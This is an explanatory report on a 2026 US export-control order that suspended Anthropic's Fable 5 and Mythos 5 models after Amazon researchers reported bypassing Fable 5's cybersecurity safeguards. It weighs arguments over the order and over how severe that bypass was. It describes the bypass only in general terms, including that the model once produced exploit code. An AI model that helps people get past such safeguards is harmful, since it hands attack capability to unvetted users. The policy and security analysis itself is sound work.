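# Export controls on AI models that can find and exploit software flaws, and how to judge a safeguard bypass

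## What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the San Francisco company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They write and analyse software well enough to help people protect computer systems or break into them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a government licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

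The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. Officials considered Amazon's finding a threat to national security, while Anthropic and many security professionals considered it ordinary defensive work.

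### The terms of the dispute

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owner did not allow. Suppose an online shop shows each invoice on a page whose address ends in the invoice number, and does not check who is requesting the page. Anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's invoice. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw. For example, a researcher changes one digit, sees one invoice that is not hers, and reports it to the shop. An exploit is code or a set of steps that uses the flaw for a real effect, such as a program that goes through all the invoice numbers and steals the customer list.

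Defenders need much of this as badly as attackers do. The shop's own security staff have to find the flaw, and they usually want proof that it is real before they take programmers off other work to fix it. People in the field call this kind of capability dual use, because whether it helps or harms depends on who has it and what they are authorised to do.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks the requests to a model and its answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Like an email spam filter, it misses some things it should block and blocks some it should allow, and an operator who adjusts it to miss fewer dangerous ones has to accept that it will block more harmless ones. A safeguard bypass, usually called a jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards were meant to block, much as a spammer misspells a product's name to get an advertisement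 past the filter. Most bypasses work for one narrow kind of output, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a technology goes to a foreign country or person. A firm that makes thermal cameras may need a licence before it ships one overseas. US rules also cover "deemed exports". If the firm gives its design files to a foreign engineer in its Ohio office, the law may treat that as sending the files to the engineer's home country.

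### One model, released twice

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but they differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Fable 5 was for the general public. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post that this happens in under 5% of sessions, and admitted that it had tuned the classifiers to catch some harmless requests.

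Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest cyber models for defensive work. Anthropic started the programme in April 2026, when it finished an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and judged that model too dangerous for general release. The first members were 12 American technology and financial firms, and about 40 US software companies joined later.

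The safeguards are therefore the only thing preventing the public from using Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted defenders. Removing them completely would amount to an unplanned public release of that model, while bypassing a small part of them would release only a small part of its abilities. The two sides went on to argue mostly about how useful that part would be to an attacker.

Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short initial trial. The company thought that probably nobody could rule out such jailbreaks. Its stated aim was to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. To help catch them, it began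 keeping all traffic on the two models for 30 days.

A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that the company had notified the US government of the release several times and that officials did not object. A person close to the company made a stronger claim to Reuters, that the government had approved the deployment. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. On 2 June, a week before the launch, the president had signed an executive order on safety testing. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the order asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing for 30 days before general release.

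### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two sides then quarrelled over the Glasswing membership list. Herrera and Nolan, relaying the Washington Post, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm quickly once the government asked. According to the same reporting, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls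 before Fable 5 launched. If that is right, the bypass alone does not explain the order, because the Amazon report gave officials an occasion for a measure that one agency already wanted.

Amazon's finding reached the White House on Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch, but accounts differ on how. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon had already notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with officials during a scheduled call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass the same day and said that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including other companies', worried him. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says instead that Amazon was answering a request from the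 administration for feedback. At least five other companies also called senior officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), though what they reported is not known.

On Friday morning Bessent, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. Three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed. Amodei thought there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a broad jailbreak, and he asked for more time and information. He did not persuade them, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed it had "proof".

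Accounts differ most sharply on whether the government was asking or ordering at this stage. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that officials had neither begged nor asked, but had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that the call setting this deadline came at 1 p.m. Both versions come from anonymous people with a stake in the matter, but they agree that officials wanted the models withdrawn that day, that Amodei did not agree to it, and that the whole exchange took less than a day.

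The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence for something. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. The requirement covered both models and all foreign nationals worldwide. Under the export rules, foreign persons include anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the requirement also applied to users in American cities and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, many of whom needed the models for their work. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for failure to comply.

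News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. The Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026) says he gave no basis for them. A Reuters report, which ran as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named the kind of user he feared but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, did not explain what such a user could do with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary who runs export controls at Commerce, later told a House committee that no review by other agencies had preceded the letter and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

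Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., a little over three days after Fable 5 became public. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that it had no other way to comply with the order. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time. Anthropic's other models remained available.

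### Eighteen days under the order

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration on technology, had already written that the matter "should be easily resolved" and that the next move was Anthropic's. But by Tuesday the talks had stalled, with the controls still in place. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists in AI security consider impossible with current techniques.

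On Sunday 14 June, a group of security professionals from outside the company, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. They argued that the bypass had only enabled secure code review and that several other models could do the same. News coverage followed on Monday, including Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Reuters counted more than 80 signatories on the first day, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and SC Media soon put the number above 100.

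Questions about the order's legal basis followed. On 18 June, a congressional letter to Lutnick said the order appeared to be a significant new application of export control powers (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

The Commerce Department first relaxed the restrictions on Friday 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick wrote in a letter that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he was satisfied with the safeguards. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable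 5 stayed under the full restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list and the licence terms, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026), which was based on a copy of the letter.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model rather than on the model itself, since the government could name every organisation on the list but hardly any of Fable 5's users. Foreign members of Glasswing were not on the list. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days.

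On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own products, and the large cloud platforms were to follow. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners. Anthropic has since released two successors to Fable 5, the newer of which is *Claude Fable 5.2*.

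### What Anthropic changed and what it promised

Anthropic made a small technical change. It trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives a higher figure, 99.9%.) The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's description, but if CAISI did say that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the order its own department had issued.

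This is much less than the unbreakable safeguards that officials had reportedly demanded. The government lifted the controls even though Anthropic still said that people would find some jailbreaks of its models.

Anthropic's commitments went beyond the repair. It promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company engineers working beside the government's testers. It said it would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and give the government the new safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. It offered dedicated teams and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work with the government and its competitors towards a shared security standard, which it described as voluntary.

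Anthropic had also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common method for rating how severe a jailbreak is. It set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme through which outside researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5.

It is hard to tell how far any of this was a condition for lifting the controls. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Anthropic presented its list partly as a continuation of nearly two years of testing with government partners. Bove judged that the settlement returned the market to where it had stood before the order, except that Anthropic would now work more closely with the White House.

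### Which documents are public

Bloomberg published Lutnick's 12 June letter four days after he sent it, and reporters have quoted the decisive passages of the 26 and 30 June letters. Anthropic's posts, the open letter and the congressional letter are public.

Amazon's report is not public, and the company declined to share details of its discussions with the government. Outsiders know the contents mainly from Anthropic, which was contesting the order when it first described them, and from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic showed her a copy, and she said "It's not a jailbreak", as Ma (2026) reported in *'It's not a jailbreak'*. Moussouris has relevant expertise and also signed the open letter. On the government's side, there is a White House official's remark to Politico about the NSA's check, with no account of what the agency tested or found.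 Anyone judging how serious the bypass was therefore has to rely on descriptions by the parties or by Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose to show the report.

The June order leaves open when a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws justifies a legal control on who may use it, and when a bypass of the model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. Other governments and developers will also have to answer these questions.

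## The case for restricting the models

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on 13 June, the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks thought the refusal conflicted with Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first, since the company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He denied any link to the Pentagon dispute and said the administration wanted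 to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the bypass.

Sacks was summarising what others had told him. He introduced the post as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, and *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) does not name him among the officials who took part in the calls with Amodei.

### The argument in six premises

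Other officials and a few outside writers have filled in what Sacks left out. Together their statements make up this argument:

1. The underlying model is exceptionally good at attacking software, and its maker says so.
2. The public uses that same model, with only Anthropic's safeguards to hold back its most dangerous abilities.
3. A partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted got past those safeguards within two days of the release.
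4. In the first days nobody could know how far the bypass reached or who else had found it.
5. Anthropic kept the product on sale when officials asked it to repair the fault or withdraw the model.
6. Waiting could lead to harm that nobody could undo, while the government could end a pause at any time.

Anyone who accepts all six has good reason to stop access first and then work out how severe the bypass is. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless defended the order on nearly the same grounds in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calling a fast and sweeping suspension "the conservative move" because it prevented a sensitive capability from spreading while officials examined the technical merits.

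### What officials knew about the model and the bypass

The claims about the model's power come from Anthropic. In its June redeployment post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and that this makes it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". The post appeared after the order, but Anthropic had given similar warnings since April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so officials who treated the model as dangerous were accepting what the company had said.

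Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers on the traffic, and searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse. If a prompt gets past the first two safeguards, the third may still detect it, and Anthropic can close the account. By then, however, the user already has the answer, and if that answer is a working exploit, closing the account does not stop them from using it.

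Amazon was a credible source for the claim that the safeguards had failed, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from any damage to the company. Officials also say they did not rely on Amazon alone. "It wasn't based on a phone call", Kessler told the House committee, according to S&P Global. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. A US official likewise told Axios, in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that the government had run its own tests. Neither described the tests, and less than a day passed between Amazon's warning and the order, so any testing before the order must have been brief.

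Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If true, this would almost justify the order by itself. But the article gives no technical detail, and both Anthropic and Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, describe a far more limited bypass.

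### How a narrow bypass can warn of a wider one

Amodei told officials during the calls that the bypass was specific. A defender of the order can accept this and still worry, because one successful bypass shows that a safeguard can fail but doesn't establish why it failed.

Suppose a night guard lets a stranger into an office building on an expired pass. The stranger walks to the canteen, takes nothing and leaves. The guard may have been distracted for a moment, or he may never read the dates on passes, in which case anyone with an old pass can reach the server room. The owner cannot tell which from one visit, and so has good reason to check the guard before the next night.

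A classifier learns from examples to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. A prompt may get past it because the examples did not cover that case, and developers can often close this gap by adding more examples. Or the prompt may have exploited a general weakness in how the classifier judges requests, in which case a similar approach could work for much more dangerous tasks. Testers can only find out by trying the technique on many other tasks, and by 12 June they had had little time to do so.

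According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Unlike Amazon, which reported what it found, a foreign intelligence service would have kept the bypass secret and continued to use it.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the order, explains its defenders' reasoning with an analogy. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, what matters is that it got out. Mowshowitz would accept this reasoning in many other cases, particularly in AI safety, but he thinks nothing escaped here, because the model was doing what Anthropic meant it to do.

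Anthropic's design gives some support to the milder reading. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin, and some bypasses will let through only those requests. On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic said that every bypass of Fable 5 reported so far was of this minor kind. On 12 June officials had only Anthropic's assurance, Amazon's report and whatever the NSA had told them.

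### Acting before anyone knows the severity

A government can reasonably act on a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose, for illustration, that officials saw one chance in twenty that the bypass would lead to a serious attack before Anthropic could close it. If a pause removed that risk, it would be justified whenever the attack would do more than twenty times as much damage as the pause. An attack on a national payment system might well do that much damage, unlike the theft of one shop's customer list. Herrera and Nolan report that Bessent, who led the administration's response to Mythos, was worried mainly about the global financial system.

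The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily officials can correct them. If officials had left Fable 5 online and an attacker had used it to find flaws in a bank's software, the attacker could have exploited those flaws until the bank repaired them. If officials took the model offline unnecessarily, they could put it back. The models did return after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's 30 June announcement, which referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" implies that the risk had changed during the review.

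The same reasoning justifies only a limited pause. Each day of testing that turns up nothing worse makes a serious bypass less likely, while the harm from the pause keeps growing. A pause also removes less risk if attackers can get the same help from other models. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so how soon the pause ended depended on the officials who had imposed it. The US official who spoke to Axios explained the delay by saying that Anthropic's engineers had come to Washington to show that they had already resolved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA had found the changes insufficient and asked for more.

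Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its own national security agencies, which might take a few weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. This reason would justify a delay even if Amazon had found something trivial. It would also apply after the bypass was repaired, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's promise that the government would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the fault.

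### Why the order covered Mythos 5 as well

The government also restricted Mythos 5, and the case for doing so depends on whether Anthropic could keep the model away from the foreign military intelligence users Lutnick named in his letter. A failure in Fable 5's safeguards does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which never had those cybersecurity safeguards and went only to selected organisations.

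Officials had some grounds for doubt. Tom's Hardware reported that in April outsiders had used information from a data breach to gain access to the restricted Mythos model. The White House told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the organisation, a global telecoms firm, without any such threat.

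The day after the order, Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said the government had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass and the controls. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later concluded that the story had confused the June events with the brief incident weeks earlier. The earlier lapses may still have given officials reason to distrust Anthropic's control over access, but they are weak evidence of a new leak in June.

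### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks's most serious accusation is that Amodei refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and so "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source on the government's side also told Axios that the company had at first declined to act and dismissed the bypass as "not a real issue". A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business.

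Officials also said that Anthropic had told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not come to the phone. An Anthropic spokesperson called the retreat claim "absolutely false". Cai and Haslett cite a person close to the company who said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that Anthropic offered them other senior leaders, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic says that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and calls the affair a misunderstanding. The statement does not address the charge that Anthropic refused to fix the problem. The direct denials come from unnamed people close to the company. One told Axios that Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the issue, and another told Fox Business that the company never refused a fix.

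These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns withdrawing the model and the other concerns repairing it. Officials told Politico that Amodei made no commitment to pull Fable 5. The person who told Fox Business that the company never refused a fix did not say it had agreed to withdraw the model. By Anthropic's account, officials allowed 90 minutes. A repair was hardly possible in that time, since the company later needed more than two weeks to produce one that CAISI and the NSA would accept. Withdrawal was therefore the only practical option that Friday, and Amodei did not agree to it.

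The precautionary argument requires only that Fable 5 would otherwise have stayed online over the weekend. Sacks's accusation of putting sales above safety also requires evidence of motive. Amodei said he thought the bypass carried little risk, and a person who believes that can keep a product running without putting sales above safety. Mowshowitz considers the government's technical claim nonsense, but he still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued its case, as a matter of political realism.

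Lutnick made clear on the night of the order that he wanted the model withdrawn. When Amodei called to say that the letter meant the model could not remain available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. By September his view of the company had changed. He said in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), "They've done what we asked", and added that the administration now trusted Anthropic.

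### What tests could settle and what they could not

Much of this argument depends on checkable facts. To measure what the bypass let attackers do, Mowshowitz proposes starting with real, unpatched software for which Mythos had built an exploit that weaker models could not. One group would use the reported technique to attack that software through Fable 5, without knowing where the flaw was, while another group tried with the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

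Anthropic concluded from its own testing that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. But its published comparison covers the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find, and does not show how Fable 5 would have done on harder targets. Anthropic's 30 days of stored traffic might show whether anyone else had used the technique, and notes from the calls could show what officials asked for and what Amodei answered.

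Supporters of the order consider it worse to wrongly leave a model online than to wrongly remove it. The first mistake harms hospitals, banks and others whose systems attackers break into, and who had no say in the model's release. The second harms Anthropic and its customers, including the security teams that use the model for defence. No test can settle how likely a serious attack must be before a government may switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users, or who should bear the harm if officials get it wrong, and supporters do not want a company that earns money from the model to make that choice.

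Some of the order's critics accept part of this case. Transformer, which called the order arbitrary, agrees that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who also criticised the order, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted. Amodei went further in an essay published shortly before the order, writing that the government should have the power to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A defender of the order could argue that Amazon had provided such an assessment. But Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Rozenshtein doubts that Amodei had in mind a letter without standards, based on contested facts.

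## The case against the June controls

Few of the order's critics denied that a government should be able to take a dangerous model off the market. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that officials should have that power, provided they use it through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The critics objected to how officials had used it in June, for four reasons that they often didn't separate: Fable 5 had done nothing dangerous for Amazon's researchers, other models would do what it had done, the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems, and the government had singled out a company it disliked.

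### The open letter

Alex Stamos, chief product officer at the security firm Corridor, signed the letter *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which had 54 signatures when Poireault (2026) reported on it in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, also signed.

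The signatories asked the government to end the controls and commit to an open, scientific and transparent way of assessing AI risks in future. They accepted that some regulation was needed, but wanted it based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions used only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety.

They described models of the Mythos class as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and Kimi 2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot could do the same secure code review (checking code for flaws so that its owner can fix them) as in Amazon's report. By their estimate, Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run or alter, were only months behind the best American models. They thought it dangerous to take the best tools from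 defenders while adversaries were catching up so quickly.

Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for her firm Luta Security, Moussouris acknowledged that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. She explained that her colleagues signed because they believed that "whatever the paper says, it is not worth kneecapping our defenses". The letter is therefore good evidence of what practitioners think of the models they use every day, but nearly all of them relied on Anthropic and Moussouris for what Amazon found, so it is weak evidence on that point.

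Many of them also had a stake in the matter, since they sell security products or run teams that use these models. Moussouris's firm helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising. Axios reported that the administration viewed a security expert whom Anthropic had enlisted, apparently Moussouris, as a "radical Democrat". Mowshowitz thought her politics irrelevant and said he had seen nobody claim that her account of the report was wrong.

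### Why the four arguments can come apart

Some opponents of the order accepted only one or two of the four arguments. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and did not sign the letter, told Poireault that the official reaction suggested the worries about jailbreaks were real. He still thought that cutting off access so abruptly "creates chaos". Davi Ottenheimer, another security specialist who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after earlier presenting them as a threat.

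The claim that the behaviour was harmless comes mainly from the two critics who had seen the report. Moussouris considered the prompts ordinary defensive requests, and Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known. The signatories and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, repeated the claim. Of the critics' claims, this is the hardest for outsiders to check. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company's statement of 12 June had mentioned only finding and fixing flaws.

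Even if that code was dangerous, the argument that other models can do the same thing could still be right. An attacker who can get the same code from GPT-5.5 loses nothing when Fable 5 becomes unavailable. Anthropic said it had confirmed that other public models could find the flaws in Amazon's report without a bypass. Conversely, a model might have a harmless ability that no competitor can match.

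Moussouris and the signatories put the most weight on the harm to defenders. That harm doesn't depend on what Amazon found, because the order removed everything both models could do, not just the behaviour in the report. Security teams would lose just as much if the bypass were serious, though a serious enough bypass might make that loss worth accepting.

Senator Warner and some other members of Congress accused the government of political motives, while R Street objected that it had applied the controls selectively to a "disfavored firm". Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and did not accuse the government of acting from a grudge. Motive is also weak evidence of whether the order was correct, because officials can be right when they act out of spite and wrong when they act in good faith.

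Two of the arguments are hard to reconcile. Zack Korman, who co-founded the AI security firm Embroidery, complained that statements in the open letter "contradict each other", SC Media reported. If other models are as good, defenders can switch to them and lose little, but if defenders lost something they could not replace, an attacker who got past the safeguards might gain something equally hard to find elsewhere.

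The signatories can answer that they said other models could match the behaviour in Amazon's report, whereas the order took away everything Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do. But their claim that the models as a whole are "not uniquely good" weakens their argument that defenders lost something. Korman added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic admits so few organisations to Glasswing.

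### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic also argued that applying the order's standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. The company had commercial reasons to present its own problem as an industry-wide one. Herrera and Nolan report that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion and that it had filed to list its shares, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were competing for its customers.

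The argument works only if every frontier model has some bypass and even the narrowest bypass is enough to justify a control.

The first is well supported, since Anthropic and many outside specialists agree that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

The second is doubtful, because officials never announced such a standard. They came closest in mid-June, when they reportedly demanded unbreakable safeguards. Anthropic's conclusion would follow from that demand, but officials lifted the controls without getting such safeguards.

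Officials gave narrower standards in their own explanations. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). On this view, a bypass matters only if the underlying model is powerful enough, so GPT-5.5 could stay on sale. The official also said that any future model past that level would have to go through the government before release.

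This reply is stronger for June 2026 than for later months, because the threshold stays fixed while models improve. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos within months. Once every leading developer has a model above the threshold, a rule that treats any bypass as sufficient grounds for controls would apply to all of them. Anthropic was therefore wrong if it meant that officials were already applying a rule that would stop the industry, but right that such a rule would eventually do so.

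A senior official gave Fox Business another explanation, that the controls resulted from how Anthropic responded to the problem. A rule that developers must repair a bypass when officials ask would let releases continue as long as developers can make the repairs. But Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic's new classifier showed that she was too pessimistic about the repair but right that it would have a drawback, in this case more false alarms.

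A standard based on bypasses also gives companies a reason to install fewer safeguards, unless officials ask what the model would have done without the bypass. If a developer never blocks a request, there is no block to bypass. R Street wrote that Amazon's technique also works on GPT-5.5, but by Anthropic's account GPT-5.5 found the flaws when asked directly.

### The charge of selective treatment

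The June order named one company's models and did not cover GPT-5.5. R Street argued that a control grounded in national security would apply consistently across the industry, and objected that the government had published no criteria and given no notice. Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), adds that the order gave OpenAI an advantage and did little for security. He notes that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Mythos Preview succeeded more often. Those results also fit the officials' case, since officials had claimed only that Mythos was more capable than its rivals.

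Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what "principled distinctions, if any" his department was making among advanced models, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators were still asking for criteria that would separate isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from unacceptable capabilities, and that would treat developers with comparable models alike. In their letter, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the senators conceded that officials "may have been responding to real security concerns". Their complaint about secret, improvised standards would therefore apply even if Amazon had found something serious.

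Axios reported that some officials blamed Anthropic for its treatment, saying it had failed to "honor" the president's executive order on testing. R Street noted that this voluntary order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, and said the June directive was exactly the kind of regime the president had rejected. According to Mowshowitz, the order's testing process was not due to start until 31 July, so Anthropic could not have completed it before releasing Fable 5 in June. Anthropic said it had spent the weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government and others.

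On 26 June OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration, and a week later Axios reported that the release was still on hold. This weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic. The methods also differed, since OpenAI's restriction came out of talks, while Anthropic received a formal order, with a threat of criminal penalties, within hours of the first call.

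The suspicion of a political motive comes mainly from the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation two to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

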